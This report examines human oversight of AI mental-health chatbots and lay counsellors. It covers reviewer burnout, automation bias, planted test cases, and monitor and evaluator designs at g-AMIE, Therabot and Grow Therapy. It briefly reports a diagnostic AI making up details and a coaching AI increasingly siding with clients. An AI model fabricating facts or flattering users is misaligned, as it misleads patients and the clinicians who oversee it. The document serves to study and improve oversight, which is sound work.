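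Loss of privacy after escalation is a problem in human programmes too. More than half of the Shamiri caseworkers who answered a survey raised concerns about how schools handled sensitive cases, and one said that students were reluctant to talk because they expected everyone to find out. The plan for a Shamiri trial, *Testing the effects of the Shamiri Intervention and its components*, was therefore to tell school staff about students at medium or high risk of suicide but not routinely about those at low risk. Users of an AI tool can respond to unwanted interventions by avoiding the words that trigger them, and the monitor would then miss more people who are in danger.

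The strength of the response should depend on how serious the danger is and how certain the assessment is. *An Integrative Adapt Therapy for common mental health symptoms and adaptive stress* reports a trial with refugees in Malaysia in which people at low risk had weekly monitoring and a safety plan. Staff referred people at moderate risk to psychiatric services and told a trusted person. They reserved round-the-clock monitoring and possible hospital admission for people at high risk. An AI service could set a low threshold for asking the user a question and a higher one for alerting a clinician. The clinician would talk to the user where possible, then decide whether to call the family or an ambulance.

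## Supervisor burnout and loss of attention

The person who receives an alert, or who listens to a counsellor describe a difficult session, may be exhausted or inattentive. Burnout is a mix of exhaustion, cynicism about the work and a feeling of being ineffective that builds up under prolonged stress. Researchers have studied it a fair amount in lay counsellors but hardly at all in their supervisors. Lapses of attention are a separate problem, because even a rested and contented reviewer can miss a rare danger after hours of uneventful reading.

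### Burnout among lay counsellors

*What about lay counselors' experiences of task-shifting mental health interventions?* (Wall, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 20 people in Kenya who had trained to give family therapy without pay. The interviewer asked whether they had ever felt so compressed or stretched, like a spring, that they could not continue. Twelve said they had at times. The usual cause was a family that kept missing appointments or made no progress, and the feeling often lifted when the family turned up or improved.

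Some of the eight counsellors who had not felt burnt out credited this to supervisors who phoned to check on them. But some of the burnt-out counsellors felt that they could not meet their supervisors' expectations and wanted to avoid supervision altogether. Struggling counsellors may therefore be the ones who miss supervision, so programmes should probably treat a missed meeting as a warning sign.

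A larger Kenyan survey supports the same conclusion. In *Organization-level determinants for low secondary traumatic stress in lay counselors*, Dahiya, Johnson and colleagues (2026) looked for working conditions associated with low secondary traumatic stress among 237 teachers and community health volunteers who had treated bereaved children. Secondary traumatic stress resembles post-traumatic stress but comes from hearing about other people's traumas. Among the volunteers, a good relationship with the supervisor was enough by itself to predict low stress. Among the teachers, it predicted low stress only in combination with a good working environment. The survey measured stress once, after the treatment, so it is also possible that counsellors who were coping well rated their supervisors more highly.

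Lay counsellors' burnout also varies with their other job. *Lay counselor burnout and turnover across systems* (Lucid, Martin and colleagues, 2020) followed 60 Kenyan teachers and health volunteers who took on trauma therapy. At the start, the volunteers were more burnt out by their ordinary role than the teachers were. About six months later, the teachers were more burnt out by the counselling and more inclined to leave their jobs.

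Project MIND, a South African trial, shows how extra work can crowd out supervision. For *Task Sharing or Task Dumping*, Jacobs, Myers and colleagues (2020) interviewed 18 counsellors in primary care clinics. The project had hired eight specifically to deliver its treatment. The other ten had to fit it around their existing HIV work, for a stipend just above the minimum wage. Many of them felt that the clinics were "dumping" tasks on them, and one pointed out that an hour with one patient could leave colleagues with another 20 or 30 to see.

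Both groups had the same kind of weekly supervision. All ten counsellors with existing duties had trouble keeping to the schedule because patients came first when the clinic was busy. The eight with a single job did not report this problem. Treatment was only three weekly sessions, so a counsellor who missed two supervision meetings in a row could begin and finish a patient's treatment without discussing it in supervision.

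When the meetings did take place, the counsellor first talked about recent difficulties at work or at home and how they had coped, before the two of them discussed patients and recordings. Counsellors said this debriefing helped them look after themselves and avoid burning out. They also valued being able to message the supervisor between meetings. Jacobs and colleagues concluded that counsellors needed much more emotional support than the project team had expected. The interviews can't show how much burnout the debriefing prevented. Eleven other counsellors declined to take part because of their workload, so the study may have missed those under the most strain.

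Counsellors can get much less support outside a trial. Mokhele, Sineke and colleagues (2023) surveyed 55 lay HIV counsellors in Johannesburg clinics for *Who is providing HIV testing services?* Sixty per cent felt overwhelmed by their workload, 41% said that professional supervision and support were inadequate, and 18% had symptoms of major depression. These symptoms were more common among newer staff, affecting 8 of the 24 counsellors with five years' experience or less and 2 of the 31 with more. Experience may protect people, or depressed counsellors may leave before they become experienced. Half of those surveyed strongly intended to leave.

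### What is known about supervisors

The evidence on supervisors comes mostly from interviews and descriptions of programmes. Specialists lack time, training and pay for supervising, and they may also need help doing it. One academic told Kemp and colleagues that clinical psychologists "need supervision to be able to provide supervision". Counsellors in that academic's own programme came to the office every week but still did not get adequate supervision.

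Project MIND guarded against this problem by giving its supervisor a weekly supervision meeting with a psychologist and a separate weekly debriefing. A trial in Khayelitsha, near Cape Town, relied more heavily on one person. *A process evaluation exploring the lay counsellor experience* (Munodawafa, Lund and Schneider, 2017) describes a mental health counsellor who trained six lay counsellors, supervised them for two to three hours a week and rated their recorded sessions. A senior psychologist gave extra support twice a month. If the mental health counsellor had burnt out, the trial would have lost its trainer, supervisor and main rater of fidelity at once. Munodawafa and colleagues interviewed the lay counsellors and rated their sessions, but did not measure burnout in the supervisor.

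Several studies have measured burnout among people who do similar work. Cook's *Exploring the Prevalence and Predictors of Staff Wellbeing within Healthcare Professionals* (2024) surveyed 400 practitioners in England's NHS Talking Therapies. By the survey's criteria, 51% had mild to moderate burnout and 46% had severe burnout, leaving only 3% without it. This extreme result suggests that the cut-off was low, that unhappy staff were more likely to answer, or both. Other estimates are lower. The Psychologist cites a 2017 study in which 69% of the service's low-intensity practitioners were burnt out, and *Exploring AI-personalized visualization of the safe place in virtual reality* cites a review of 62 studies that put the rate among mental health professionals at about 40%.

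In Cook's survey, low-intensity practitioners, who see many patients briefly, reported more burnout than colleagues who give longer treatments. This comparison is more informative than the survey's percentages, and it is worrying for AI oversight, where a reviewer may spend only minutes on each person.

Crisis-line workers are probably the closest match to clinicians who answer alerts from an AI tool. They deal with one distressed stranger after another and rarely find out what happened next. *Holding the Line* (Sercombe, Devine and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 422 of them in Australia. One in five had high compassion fatigue, meaning stress from engaging with other people's trauma, and 30.5% had high or very high psychological distress, compared with about 10% of the general population. Forty per cent said that conversations ending in uncertainty had harmed their own mental health. Most also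 found the work satisfying.

On a distress scale from 10 to 50, workers who mainly used text chat scored 1.9 points higher than those who mainly used the phone, after adjustment for age, experience and other differences. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.1 to 3.7, so the true difference could be trivial. Remote workers had slightly more compassion fatigue. An AI service's reviewers are likely to work through text, often from home, so the service should at least monitor how they are coping.

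*Burnout and Professional Quality of Life Amongst Crisis Hotline Responders* (Lee-Cheong, Alaverdashvili and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in Canada, younger and less experienced crisis-line responders and those on overnight shifts seemed to fare worse. The team invited 72 centres, and two managers refused because they felt too burnt out themselves. Two refusals are weak evidence, but a survey can easily miss burnt-out managers because they may feel unable to take part.

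### How overload weakens supervision

Exhausted staff can put patients at risk even when they know what to do. A study of intensive care units, *Emotional exhaustion and workload predict clinician-rated and objective patient safety*, linked both exhaustion and workload to patient safety. Nobody seems to have shown the same for supervisors of lay counsellors, but it is plausible.

A supervisor who runs short of time first cancels or shortens meetings, then stops reviewing recordings and knows only what the counsellor chooses to report. Someone still has to complete the fidelity checklist, so the supervisor may fill it in from memory or from the counsellor's description. Calls about patients at risk wait until the end of the clinic. The programme's records might look normal throughout, because the completed forms don't show whether the supervisor observed the session.

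A programme can notice supervisor burnout and loss of attention early if it tracks cancelled meetings, recordings heard in full and the time supervisors take to return urgent calls. It also has to deal with their workload. Kurniawan and colleagues argue for protected time in which lay workers can attend supervision, and supervisors need the same protection. More training would not help a psychologist whose clinic is full when the supervision meeting is scheduled.

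### Missing rare dangers

Vigilance decrement is the tendency to miss rare events more often the longer one watches for them. Norman Mackworth demonstrated it in *The Breakdown of Vigilance during Prolonged Visual Search* (1948), after the British air force became concerned that radar operators were missing submarines. For two hours, volunteers watched a pointer move round a blank dial in small steps and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second, and their performance declined little after that. Volunteers who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest did not show this decline.

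Reviewers should find it easier to stay attentive when reading conversations than when watching a pointer, because the text stays on the screen, they set their own pace, and a person's troubles are more interesting. They probably won't miss a quarter of the dangerous replies just because they have been working for an hour.

People are more likely to miss something when it is rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for a tool in cluttered images, as a baggage screener looks for a weapon. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100 did. They could look for as long as they liked, but they gave up sooner when tools were rare.

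This result seems more likely than Mackworth's to apply to transcripts. At the invented service, someone who reads 60 randomly chosen conversations a day would find a seriously harmful reply about twice a year. After months without one, most people would read faster and expect fewer problems. Harmful replies may also be harder to recognise than weapons in an X-ray, which have familiar shapes, because a reply that supports a delusion can seem kind.

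### Accepting the machine's judgement

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's judgement instead of checking for oneself. People can overlook a problem because the machine did not flag it, or follow the machine's advice when other information shows the advice is wrong.

In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulation. Some students also had a computer that prompted them when to act. When the computer gave no prompt for an event, students who had it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the computer gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about 65% of the time, although the gauges contradicted it and the researchers had told them that the gauges were always right.

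Doctors who check AI-written text make similar mistakes. In *Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Patient Portal Messaging in Primary Care* (2025), Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care doctors AI drafts of replies to simulated patients. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average the doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors, and only one doctor dealt with all four. They sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts unedited.

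Training in AI does not seem to solve the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had already had such training. All of them could consult a language model's advice on six written cases. Doctors who received sound advice throughout scored 85% for diagnostic reasoning, while those who received advice with deliberate errors in three cases scored 73%.

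Both studies are small, and neither concerned counselling. They also included far more errors than a good model would make. With a better model, a clinician would see fewer bad drafts, but would also have more reason to trust each draft and less practice at catching mistakes. The total number of harmful replies would probably still fall, but the clinician might catch a smaller share of the errors, so a service should not assume that human review removes a fixed proportion of them.

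Automation bias and vigilance decrement need different remedies. A break can restore a tired reviewer's attention, but it does little to help a well-rested reviewer who stops reading after seeing a green "low risk" label.

### The supervisor's day with an AI tool

A supervisor of lay counsellors hears about a mixture of patients. Some are in danger, but most have ordinary problems and many are getting better. If an AI tool handles the ordinary conversations alone and sends only alerts to a clinician, the clinician no longer hears about the patients with ordinary problems or those who are getting better.

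If six clinicians on duty at the invented service shared its roughly 219 daily alerts, each would handle about 36, including about three that involved a user at serious risk. Over 220 working days, each clinician would be responsible for about 700 people at serious risk. The whole Malawian phone team described earlier followed up 15 flagged people in six months.

The clinicians would also see few recoveries. The counsellors in Wall's study regained their motivation when a family improved, and one said of seeing a family heal, "you feel even much better". A clinician who passes a suicidal user to an ambulance service and opens the next alert won't know whether the user recovered unless someone reports back.

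The other 33 alerts each day would be false, and false alerts cause alert fatigue, the habit of dismissing warnings after seeing too many that did not matter. In *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about prescriptions. Many of those overrides were correct, which is how the habit forms. A clinician who has rightly closed 30 alerts in a day may close the 31st after reading only the sentence that triggered it.

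Clinicians who see only alerts may also lose their sense of what a normal conversation looks like. Colonoscopy offers a possible parallel. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) covers four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths. In procedures done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so something else may have caused the drop, but it is a reason to keep some unassisted work in clinicians' jobs.

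AI could also make a supervisor's day easier by preparing summaries, filling in forms and taking over boring routine reading. Whether the supervisor ends up better off depends mostly on whether the service uses the saved time for harder cases and rest, or fills it with more alerts.

### Limits, rotation and debriefing

Caseload limits are the most direct remedy for overload, but the hardest to staff. In *Workforce and Staffing at 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Centers* (2026), Matthews, Brooks Holliday and colleagues surveyed the American centres that answer the 988 crisis line. Of the 144 leaders who answered the question, 71% said their centre was understaffed. A service with too few reviewers can keep to a caseload limit only by handling fewer conversations or leaving alerts unanswered. It should choose between these in advance, because otherwise its reviewers will end up taking on the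 extra work.

Shorter shifts are not always better either. Matthews and colleagues cite a study in which crisis counsellors who worked more hours a week engaged callers better and less often sent emergency services without the caller's consent. Practice may explain this, or better counsellors may choose to work more. It seems sensible to limit how long people review without a break and how many night shifts they work in a row, while giving each person enough hours to stay skilled.

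Similarly, European Union rules normally limit airport baggage screeners to 20 minutes of looking at X-ray images at a time, followed by at least ten minutes of doing something else. Even 20 minutes may be too long at busy times. *When and Why Threats Go Undetected* (Meuter and Lacherez, 2016) found that screeners' detection got worse after about ten minutes when bags were coming through quickly. A conversation takes much longer to read than a bag takes to scan, so an AI service should measure how long its own reviewers stay attentive before it copies either figure.

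Rotating clinicians between tasks can restore some of the variety that AI removes. A clinician might answer alerts for two hours, then read ordinary conversations, then phone users from the previous week. The calls help the users and let the clinician learn how some of the crises ended. Someone else must cover the alerts in the meantime, so rotation works only with enough staff.

The evidence for debriefing is weaker than its popularity suggests, since most of it comes from interviews with people who liked debriefing. An hour of debriefing a week takes only about 3% of the time of a reviewer who reads for 30 hours a week. Preferably, the person who leads it should not also score the reviewer's accuracy, given how Wall's counsellors reacted when they feared falling short.

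### Judging before seeing the machine's score

A service can reduce automation bias by having reviewers record their own judgement before the software shows its score. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with help from AI. Those who had to commit to a provisional answer before seeing the AI's advice agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. The method therefore made them more independent but no better at recognising good advice.

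In AI counselling tools, an evaluator is probably most useful for detecting disagreement with the reviewer. If the reviewer marks a conversation as dangerous and the evaluator marks it as safe, a second clinician can read it, and neither judgement should automatically replace the other.

Clinicians working through a queue of alerts know that the software has flagged every conversation in it, so its assessment is harder to hide from them. In reviews after the event, the service can mix flagged and unflagged conversations and remove the labels, so that reviewers have to read each one to assess it. The service shouldn't do this with live alerts, because the delay could harm someone.

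### Planted test cases

Unlike these measures, planted cases with known faults let a service find out how many faults its reviewers miss. Many airports use software that inserts images of guns, knives and bombs into X-rays of real luggage. The software then reveals the test, whether the screener reports the threat or lets the bag through. The airport gets a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see threats far more often than they would with real passengers' luggage alone.

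The extra threats may themselves improve detection. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe et al., 2007) found that people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with common targets and immediate feedback. A reviewer of AI conversations who finds three planted faults a day has a reason to keep looking for real ones.

The more cases are planted, the more precisely the service can estimate the detection rate. If a reviewer catches 16 out of 20, the best estimate is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 56% to 94%, so it would be unfair to rank reviewers on so few cases. If a team catches 80 out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71% and 87%. The service can then use the rate to correct its count of real faults. If the team has found eight real faults and catches 80% of planted ones, the conversations it read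 probably contained about ten.

That correction works only if the planted faults are as hard to spot as the real ones. A chatbot recommending an overdose is easy to catch, so planted cases should also include a reply that gradually endorses a delusion, and dangerous conversations that the evaluator has wrongly scored as safe. With the last kind, the service can measure automation bias directly by comparing how often reviewers catch the same fault with and without the misleading score.

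Airport screening also shows how a good score on planted tests can mislead. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through checkpoints in 67 of 70 tests, although screeners there had worked with planted images for years. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including body searches, so the result is weak evidence about the X-ray operators alone. An AI service's reviewers could likewise find every planted fault while nobody answers the phone when they report one. The service should occasionally use a planted emergency to test the whole process, from the first alert to the clinician's call.

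A planted alert in a live drill must not keep a clinician from a real user, so the software should reveal the test as soon as the clinician responds and pause planting while real alerts are waiting. Reviewers should know that the service plants cases, but not which ones. When a reviewer scores low, the service should first check their workload and hours. If it goes straight to punishment, reviewers will protect themselves by flagging everything, and senior clinicians will have to deal with the false alarms.

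## Clinician review before, during or after an AI conversation

Even a reviewer who catches every dangerous reply can prevent only harm that has not happened yet, so the timing of the review matters a great deal. A company could say it has a human in the loop whether the reviewer sees the reply before the patient does, at the same moment, 15 minutes later or the following week.

Most chatbot trials have used none of these arrangements. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a 2026 review, found that most studies reported no human monitoring while people used the chatbot. Some of the best evidence therefore comes from general medicine, where doctors have supervised AI systems that talk to patients.

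### Approval before the patient receives advice

AMIE is an experimental Google system that interviews patients by text and works out what might be wrong with them. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, tested a version, g-AMIE, that separates the interview from the advice:

1. g-AMIE asks about symptoms and medical history. It may not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend a treatment, test or referral.
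2. A second AI agent checks each reply for such advice before the patient sees it, and rewrites the reply if necessary, up to three times.
3. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a case note with likely diagnoses and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
4. A doctor reads the note, with the full transcript beside it, and makes any edits. The doctor then either sends the message or arranges to follow up with the patient directly.

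Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. Each scenario ran once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career primary care doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like g-AMIE, the human interviewers had to avoid giving advice. More experienced doctors then reviewed every case without knowing who had done the interview, and a third group of doctors rated the results.

g-AMIE kept to its limits about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants did. Raters found no individual advice in 90% of its interviews, compared with 92% of theirs and 72% of the doctors'. The overseeing doctors accepted its message in 93% of scenarios, with or without edits. They spent about 40% less time than doctors in an earlier study had needed for a full text consultation.

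The doctors' edits improved the diagnosis in only four of the 60 scenarios and made it worse in 13. Independent raters thought the doctor had failed to edit the message appropriately in 43% of cases. But the edits improved the follow-up recommendations, and the doctors consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up.

The doctors had no training in this kind of review and could not question the patient themselves. They also found the work demanding, perhaps because g-AMIE's notes were so long. They might do better with practice, but the result shows that a doctor can have complete control over a message and not use it well. We can't tell from a 93% acceptance rate whether the messages were good or the doctors approved them too readily.

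With g-AMIE, the doctor sees the interview only after it ends, so a patient who said she wanted to die would be talking to software alone. This gap would matter more in counselling. Counselling also leaves a clinician much less to hold back and approve, because the conversation is itself the treatment. Prior approval would suit a written exercise plan, or an answer to a question that can wait until tomorrow. Valley News (2026) reports that a Vermont law signed in June 2026 requires prior approval for AI-generated mental health advice.

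### A doctor who watches live

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of AMIE with real patients, recruiting 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston clinic. Each had a text conversation with AMIE up to five days before the appointment, and AMIE ended by suggesting possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor there.

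A different doctor watched every conversation through a video call with screen sharing. The patient could not see this supervisor during the chat. Seven doctors did the job in turn, after training in when to step in. They had to stop the conversation if:

- they had an immediate concern that the patient would harm themselves or someone else;
- the patient became very distressed by the conversation with the AI;
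- they saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

None of the 100 conversations was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The patients were also fairly low-risk, because clinic staff had already established that none of them needed emergency care, and the study excluded anyone whose main complaint concerned mental health. The four rules could easily be used in counselling, but the finding of no stops would not carry over.

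A live supervisor reads a harmful reply at the same time as the patient, so she can't prevent the first one, though she can prevent another. She can also correct the first straight away, and Brodeur and colleagues built this into their study. As soon as the chat ended, the supervisor talked to the patient on the same call, answered questions and corrected any errors AMIE had made. Patients therefore had little time to act on a wrong idea about their illness.

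This protection requires one doctor for each conversation, for slightly longer than the conversation lasts. That is reasonable in a first study with real patients, but a service that worked this way would save its doctors no time.

### Review within 15 minutes

Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service where members ask doctors medical questions. In 2024 it added an AI assistant, Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes a three-week trial in which Alan offered Mo to a random half of the eligible patients.

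Mo's replies went straight to the patient. A general practitioner (GP) had to rate each one within 15 minutes and could stop Mo at any point, after which it never resumed. If a message was bad enough, the GP could hide it from the patient, but then had to take over the conversation. Even when nothing went wrong, the GP had to read the whole exchange afterwards and write to the patient to confirm or add to the advice. In an urgent case, the GP could contact the patient directly.

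Patients completed 298 conversations with Mo. GPs rated 45 of its 1,265 messages as poor and hid three. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one conversation, although they judged no conversation dangerous overall. Lizée and colleagues report that the hidden messages caused no harm.

In the group that Alan offered Mo, patients typically waited 12 seconds for a reply and answered in just over a minute. Mo sent about four messages per conversation, so at that pace a patient could read all of them in five or six minutes, well before the 15-minute deadline for the GP's first rating. The doctor's compulsory message at the end probably protected patients more than the deadline did, because every patient who finished a conversation heard from a doctor, including those whose advice had seemed fine.

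The GPs who supervised Mo also supplied the safety ratings, so the trial can't show how many bad messages they overlooked. Alan funded the trial and employs most of the research team. Lizée and colleagues left the effect on doctors' workload to later research.

The trial also provides little evidence about people in crisis, because Alan switched Mo off in psychological emergencies. Mo classified 41% of conversations as outside its role, either because they concerned insurance and paperwork or because the patient showed signs of mental distress. Those patients went to a person. Excluding distressed patients was a sensible precaution, but an AI counselling tool can't do the same, because distress is the reason people use one.

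### Staff who monitored Therabot

Dartmouth College's Therabot was built for that purpose. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau's *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* studied 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder, who either used Therabot or went on a waiting list. According to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), the Therabot group had 106 people, and symptoms fell by an average of 51% among those with depression.

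Hepburn explains in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that trained clinicians and researchers reviewed the replies of the chatbot Therabot. If it sent something inappropriate, the team contacted the participant to correct it. Participants could also report errors. A separate model checked for signs of crisis. When it detected any, the participant saw a flashing button with direct links to crisis services, and a team member phoned or texted them.

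In the trial by Heinz and colleagues, staff had to intervene 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They also corrected 13 inappropriate responses. The paper gives medical advice only as an example of these responses, though accounts of the trial sometimes describe all 13 as medical advice.

About 100 people used Therabot, and they sent an average of 260 messages each. Staff corrected about one reply for every eight users, or about one reply in 2,000 if Therabot answered each message once. These figures exclude any inappropriate replies that staff failed to recognise.

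Therabot kept responding during a crisis, even if the participant ignored the button and refused the team's calls. Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who developed it with the psychiatrist Michael Heinz, told Hepburn that he would much rather people kept using something they were already willing to use. He may be right, particularly about someone who would otherwise talk to nobody. But in the trial the team was also trying to phone the participant, and without those calls the same policy would leave a suicidal user alone with a chatbot.

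The trial therefore tested Therabot together with its staff, much as trials of lay counsellors test a treatment together with its supervision. Its good results are not evidence for a similar chatbot that nobody monitors. Consistent with this, Dartmouth was still making Therabot available only in approved studies in August 2026, according to Valley News, and Heinz could not say when or whether the public would get it.

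Smaller trials have hardly tested their oversight, because so little went wrong in them. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, 8% of participants set off an alert. A clinician reviewed every alert and found none serious enough for a phone call, but the pilot had excluded people at higher risk. In *Breaking Barriers in Student Mental Health Care*, therapists could monitor the conversations and receive alerts, but they received none. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health*, a trial of the Woebot chatbot, researchers checked all the AI-generated text after the trial ended. They found no failures of the chatbot's safeguards, but they would have found any failure too late to help the participant.

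### Grow Therapy's layered system

Grow Therapy, an American company with a network of more than 25,000 mental health clinicians, has built a human-on-the-loop system for its AI coach, which clients use between therapy sessions (Scult, Havlik and colleagues, 2026, *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*). Clients had 352,649 conversations with the coach in about ten months. No clinician approves its replies or watches the conversations live.

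Oversight begins with limits on what the coach may do. It is instructed to help clients reflect and practise skills, and to send them back to their therapist for anything more. It may not diagnose, recommend medication, change a treatment plan, guide a client through a trauma or manage a crisis. Before release, the company tests it in simulated conversations. In one, a client asks for help with anxiety and only gradually reveals that they are taking more than their prescribed dose of a drug.

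While the coach prepares a reply, a second language model checks the client's message for signs of suicidal thoughts, self-harm, psychosis, violence from a partner or a medical emergency. If the concern is mild, the client gets a question about their safety and suggestions for support. If it is serious, the software pauses the conversation, shows the 988 crisis line number and notifies the client's therapist through the company's online portal. The therapist then decides whether the client can use the coach again.

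Therapists can also read their clients' conversations and switch the coach off for one client or all of them. Few clinicians have this much control over a chatbot their patients use. Scult and colleagues acknowledge that clients could open ChatGPT instead, but think clients generally see the value of a supervised tool.

The alert is less reassuring, because a therapist may be with another client, asleep or on holiday when it arrives, and the paper describes no deadline for responding and no backup. If the conversation is paused at night, the client may get only a hotline number, and nobody may read the alert until morning.

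The monitor also seems to check only the client's messages for signs of danger. If the coach gives a harmful reply to someone who shows no sign of risk, nothing in the system stops the reply, and the company would have to find it later.

An automated evaluator scores every conversation for qualities such as empathy, safety and effectiveness. Psychologists and clinical social workers then read a selection, giving priority to safety events. They read a larger share of the low-scoring and unusually long conversations, and add a random sample of those the software did not flag.

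The reviewers' reading led to at least two changes. In one, the company adjusted the monitor's thresholds after reviewers noticed that it was sending clients with panic symptoms to crisis resources unnecessarily. Later checks found fewer needless interruptions and no loss in the detection of real danger.

Reviewers also saw that the coach tended to take the client's side in quarrels with other people. The cause was its memory. As the client's version of events built up in the text the model worked from, the coach increasingly adopted the client's point of view. Engineers shortened the history available to the model, and its scores for excessive agreement improved. But a shorter memory could lose something important, such as a mention of an earlier overdose, so the company would be wise to test for that too.

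Both changes applied to everyone who used the coach afterwards. But Scult and colleagues do not quantify either improvement, and the corrections came too late for the clients whose conversations had revealed the problems.

### What the fourfold figure means

Scult and colleagues report that human reviewers judged conversations poor about four times as often when the evaluator had flagged them. The evaluator is clearly better than chance at directing reviewers to problems, but this difference doesn't show what share of the problems it finds, which depends on how much it flags.

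Suppose that 20% of flagged conversations and 5% of unflagged ones are poor. The last two columns show what happens in 10,000 conversations:

| Share flagged | Poor conversations among the flagged | Poor conversations among the unflagged | Share of poor conversations found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 475 | 17% |
| 30% | 600 | 350 | 63% |

The ratio is four to one in both rows, but the evaluator misses most of the poor conversations in the first and finds most of them in the second. Scult and colleagues write that flagging captures a substantial proportion of quality concerns, but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing what share of conversations was flagged. The reviewers may also have been able to see the evaluator's scores, which would make them more likely to agree with it.

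The paper also does not report what share of conversations clinicians read or how many people in danger the monitor missed. The company's earlier account in *Responsible AI in mental health*, by Ramotar, Scult and colleagues, says only that the clinical team reviews "a portion" of conversations. It is more careful about benefits. According to the evaluator, clients' language became more positive or hopeful in 62% of conversations, but Ramotar and colleagues describe such results as early signals, not clinical proof. People often feel a little better after talking about a problem, so without a comparison group the figure is little evidence of the coach's effect.

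Three of the paper's five contributors, including Scult, work for Grow Therapy. A fourth advises the company, and the fifth collaborates with it on research. They describe their oversight in more detail than most companies do, but they have an interest in its success.

### Does review of every output fail at scale?

The paper mainly argues that clinicians cannot review everything an AI says to a large number of people, and that trying to may even reduce safety. This argument makes claims about both cost and clinicians' attention, and each claim depends on the kind of review the company has in mind.

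If clinicians had to approve every reply before the client saw it, the argument about cost would be right. Alan's doctors typically took about five minutes to answer a patient when they wrote the replies themselves. Approving a draft might be quicker, but a client having a panic attack would still notice the wait. Clinicians would also have to be on duty through the night for clients to get support at three in the morning.

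Reading every conversation afterwards costs much less. Grow Therapy has about 1,160 conversations a day. At the invented service's reading speed, that would take 20 reviewers on duty, or a staff of about 32. The company could also divide the reading among its therapists. More than half of them have at least one client who uses the coach, and the average is about three conversations per therapist per month, which would take less than 20 minutes to read. Some therapists would have far more than the average, and all of them would reasonably expect to be paid. The company has chosen not to pay for full review and may have good reasons, but the volume alone does not make it impossible.

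The claim about attention rests on vigilance research showing that people overlook rare events, but this does not prove that reviewers find fewer faults by reading every conversation than by reading a selection. Tired reviewers who read every conversation might miss half of the harmful replies. Fresher reviewers who read only flagged conversations might recognise 90% of the harmful replies there, but they would find more overall only if the software flagged at least 56% of all harmful replies. It may well do so, but Grow Therapy has not published that percentage.

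Full review could make a service less safe in other ways. Managers might rely on it and neglect the safety monitor, or reviewers might spend so long on routine reading that they answer alerts late. The g-AMIE study also suggests a problem unrelated to rare events, since its doctors made the diagnosis worse more often than better. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' collection, Hank Greely wrote that AI might sometimes work better without "potentially interfering humans", but he thinks the people promoting AI should have to prove it.

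Others in the same collection would vary the amount of review with the task or the evidence. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron would require little supervision for booking an appointment and a good deal for a diagnosis. Jacobson would reduce oversight as evidence of safety and benefit accumulates, and believes that no generative AI is yet ready to treat diagnosed mental health conditions by itself. The underlying reason, Heinz says in the Geisel School of Medicine's *Researchers weigh the use of AI for mental health*, is that with a generative model "you can't guarantee in any particular situation how it's going to respond".

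Arthur Kleinman demands that a human always be in the loop. He also wants experts from outside the system to assess the outcomes, arguing that nobody has shown AI can evaluate its own workings without bias. Grow Therapy uses a separate model as its evaluator and has clinicians check the results. It also has outside advisers and pays for external security audits, but none of these parties has published an independent assessment of client outcomes. By Kleinman's standard, that would be a more serious omission than the lack of a clinician in each conversation.

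The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Software has to handle the seconds after a dangerous message, because no affordable number of clinicians could, but people have to find the faults that the software's designers did not anticipate. The two sides mainly disagree about how much of the conversations people should read, and that amount ought to change over the life of a product.

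### Full review in early and high-risk use

There is a strong case for having clinicians read every conversation when a tool is new, because nobody yet knows what its faults are, and a monitor or evaluator checks mainly for faults that somebody has already listed. There is also the least to read at this stage. Therabot's users averaged about six hours each, so a few people could reasonably read all their conversations.

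Full review at this stage also provides an estimate of the monitor's sensitivity, which is missing from Grow Therapy's paper. Suppose staff read every conversation of the first few hundred clients and find ten people who were in serious danger, eight of whom the monitor had flagged. The estimated sensitivity would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 44% to 97%. This is a rough estimate, but the company can use it to decide whether it is safe to start reading less or better to keep reading everything until there are more cases.

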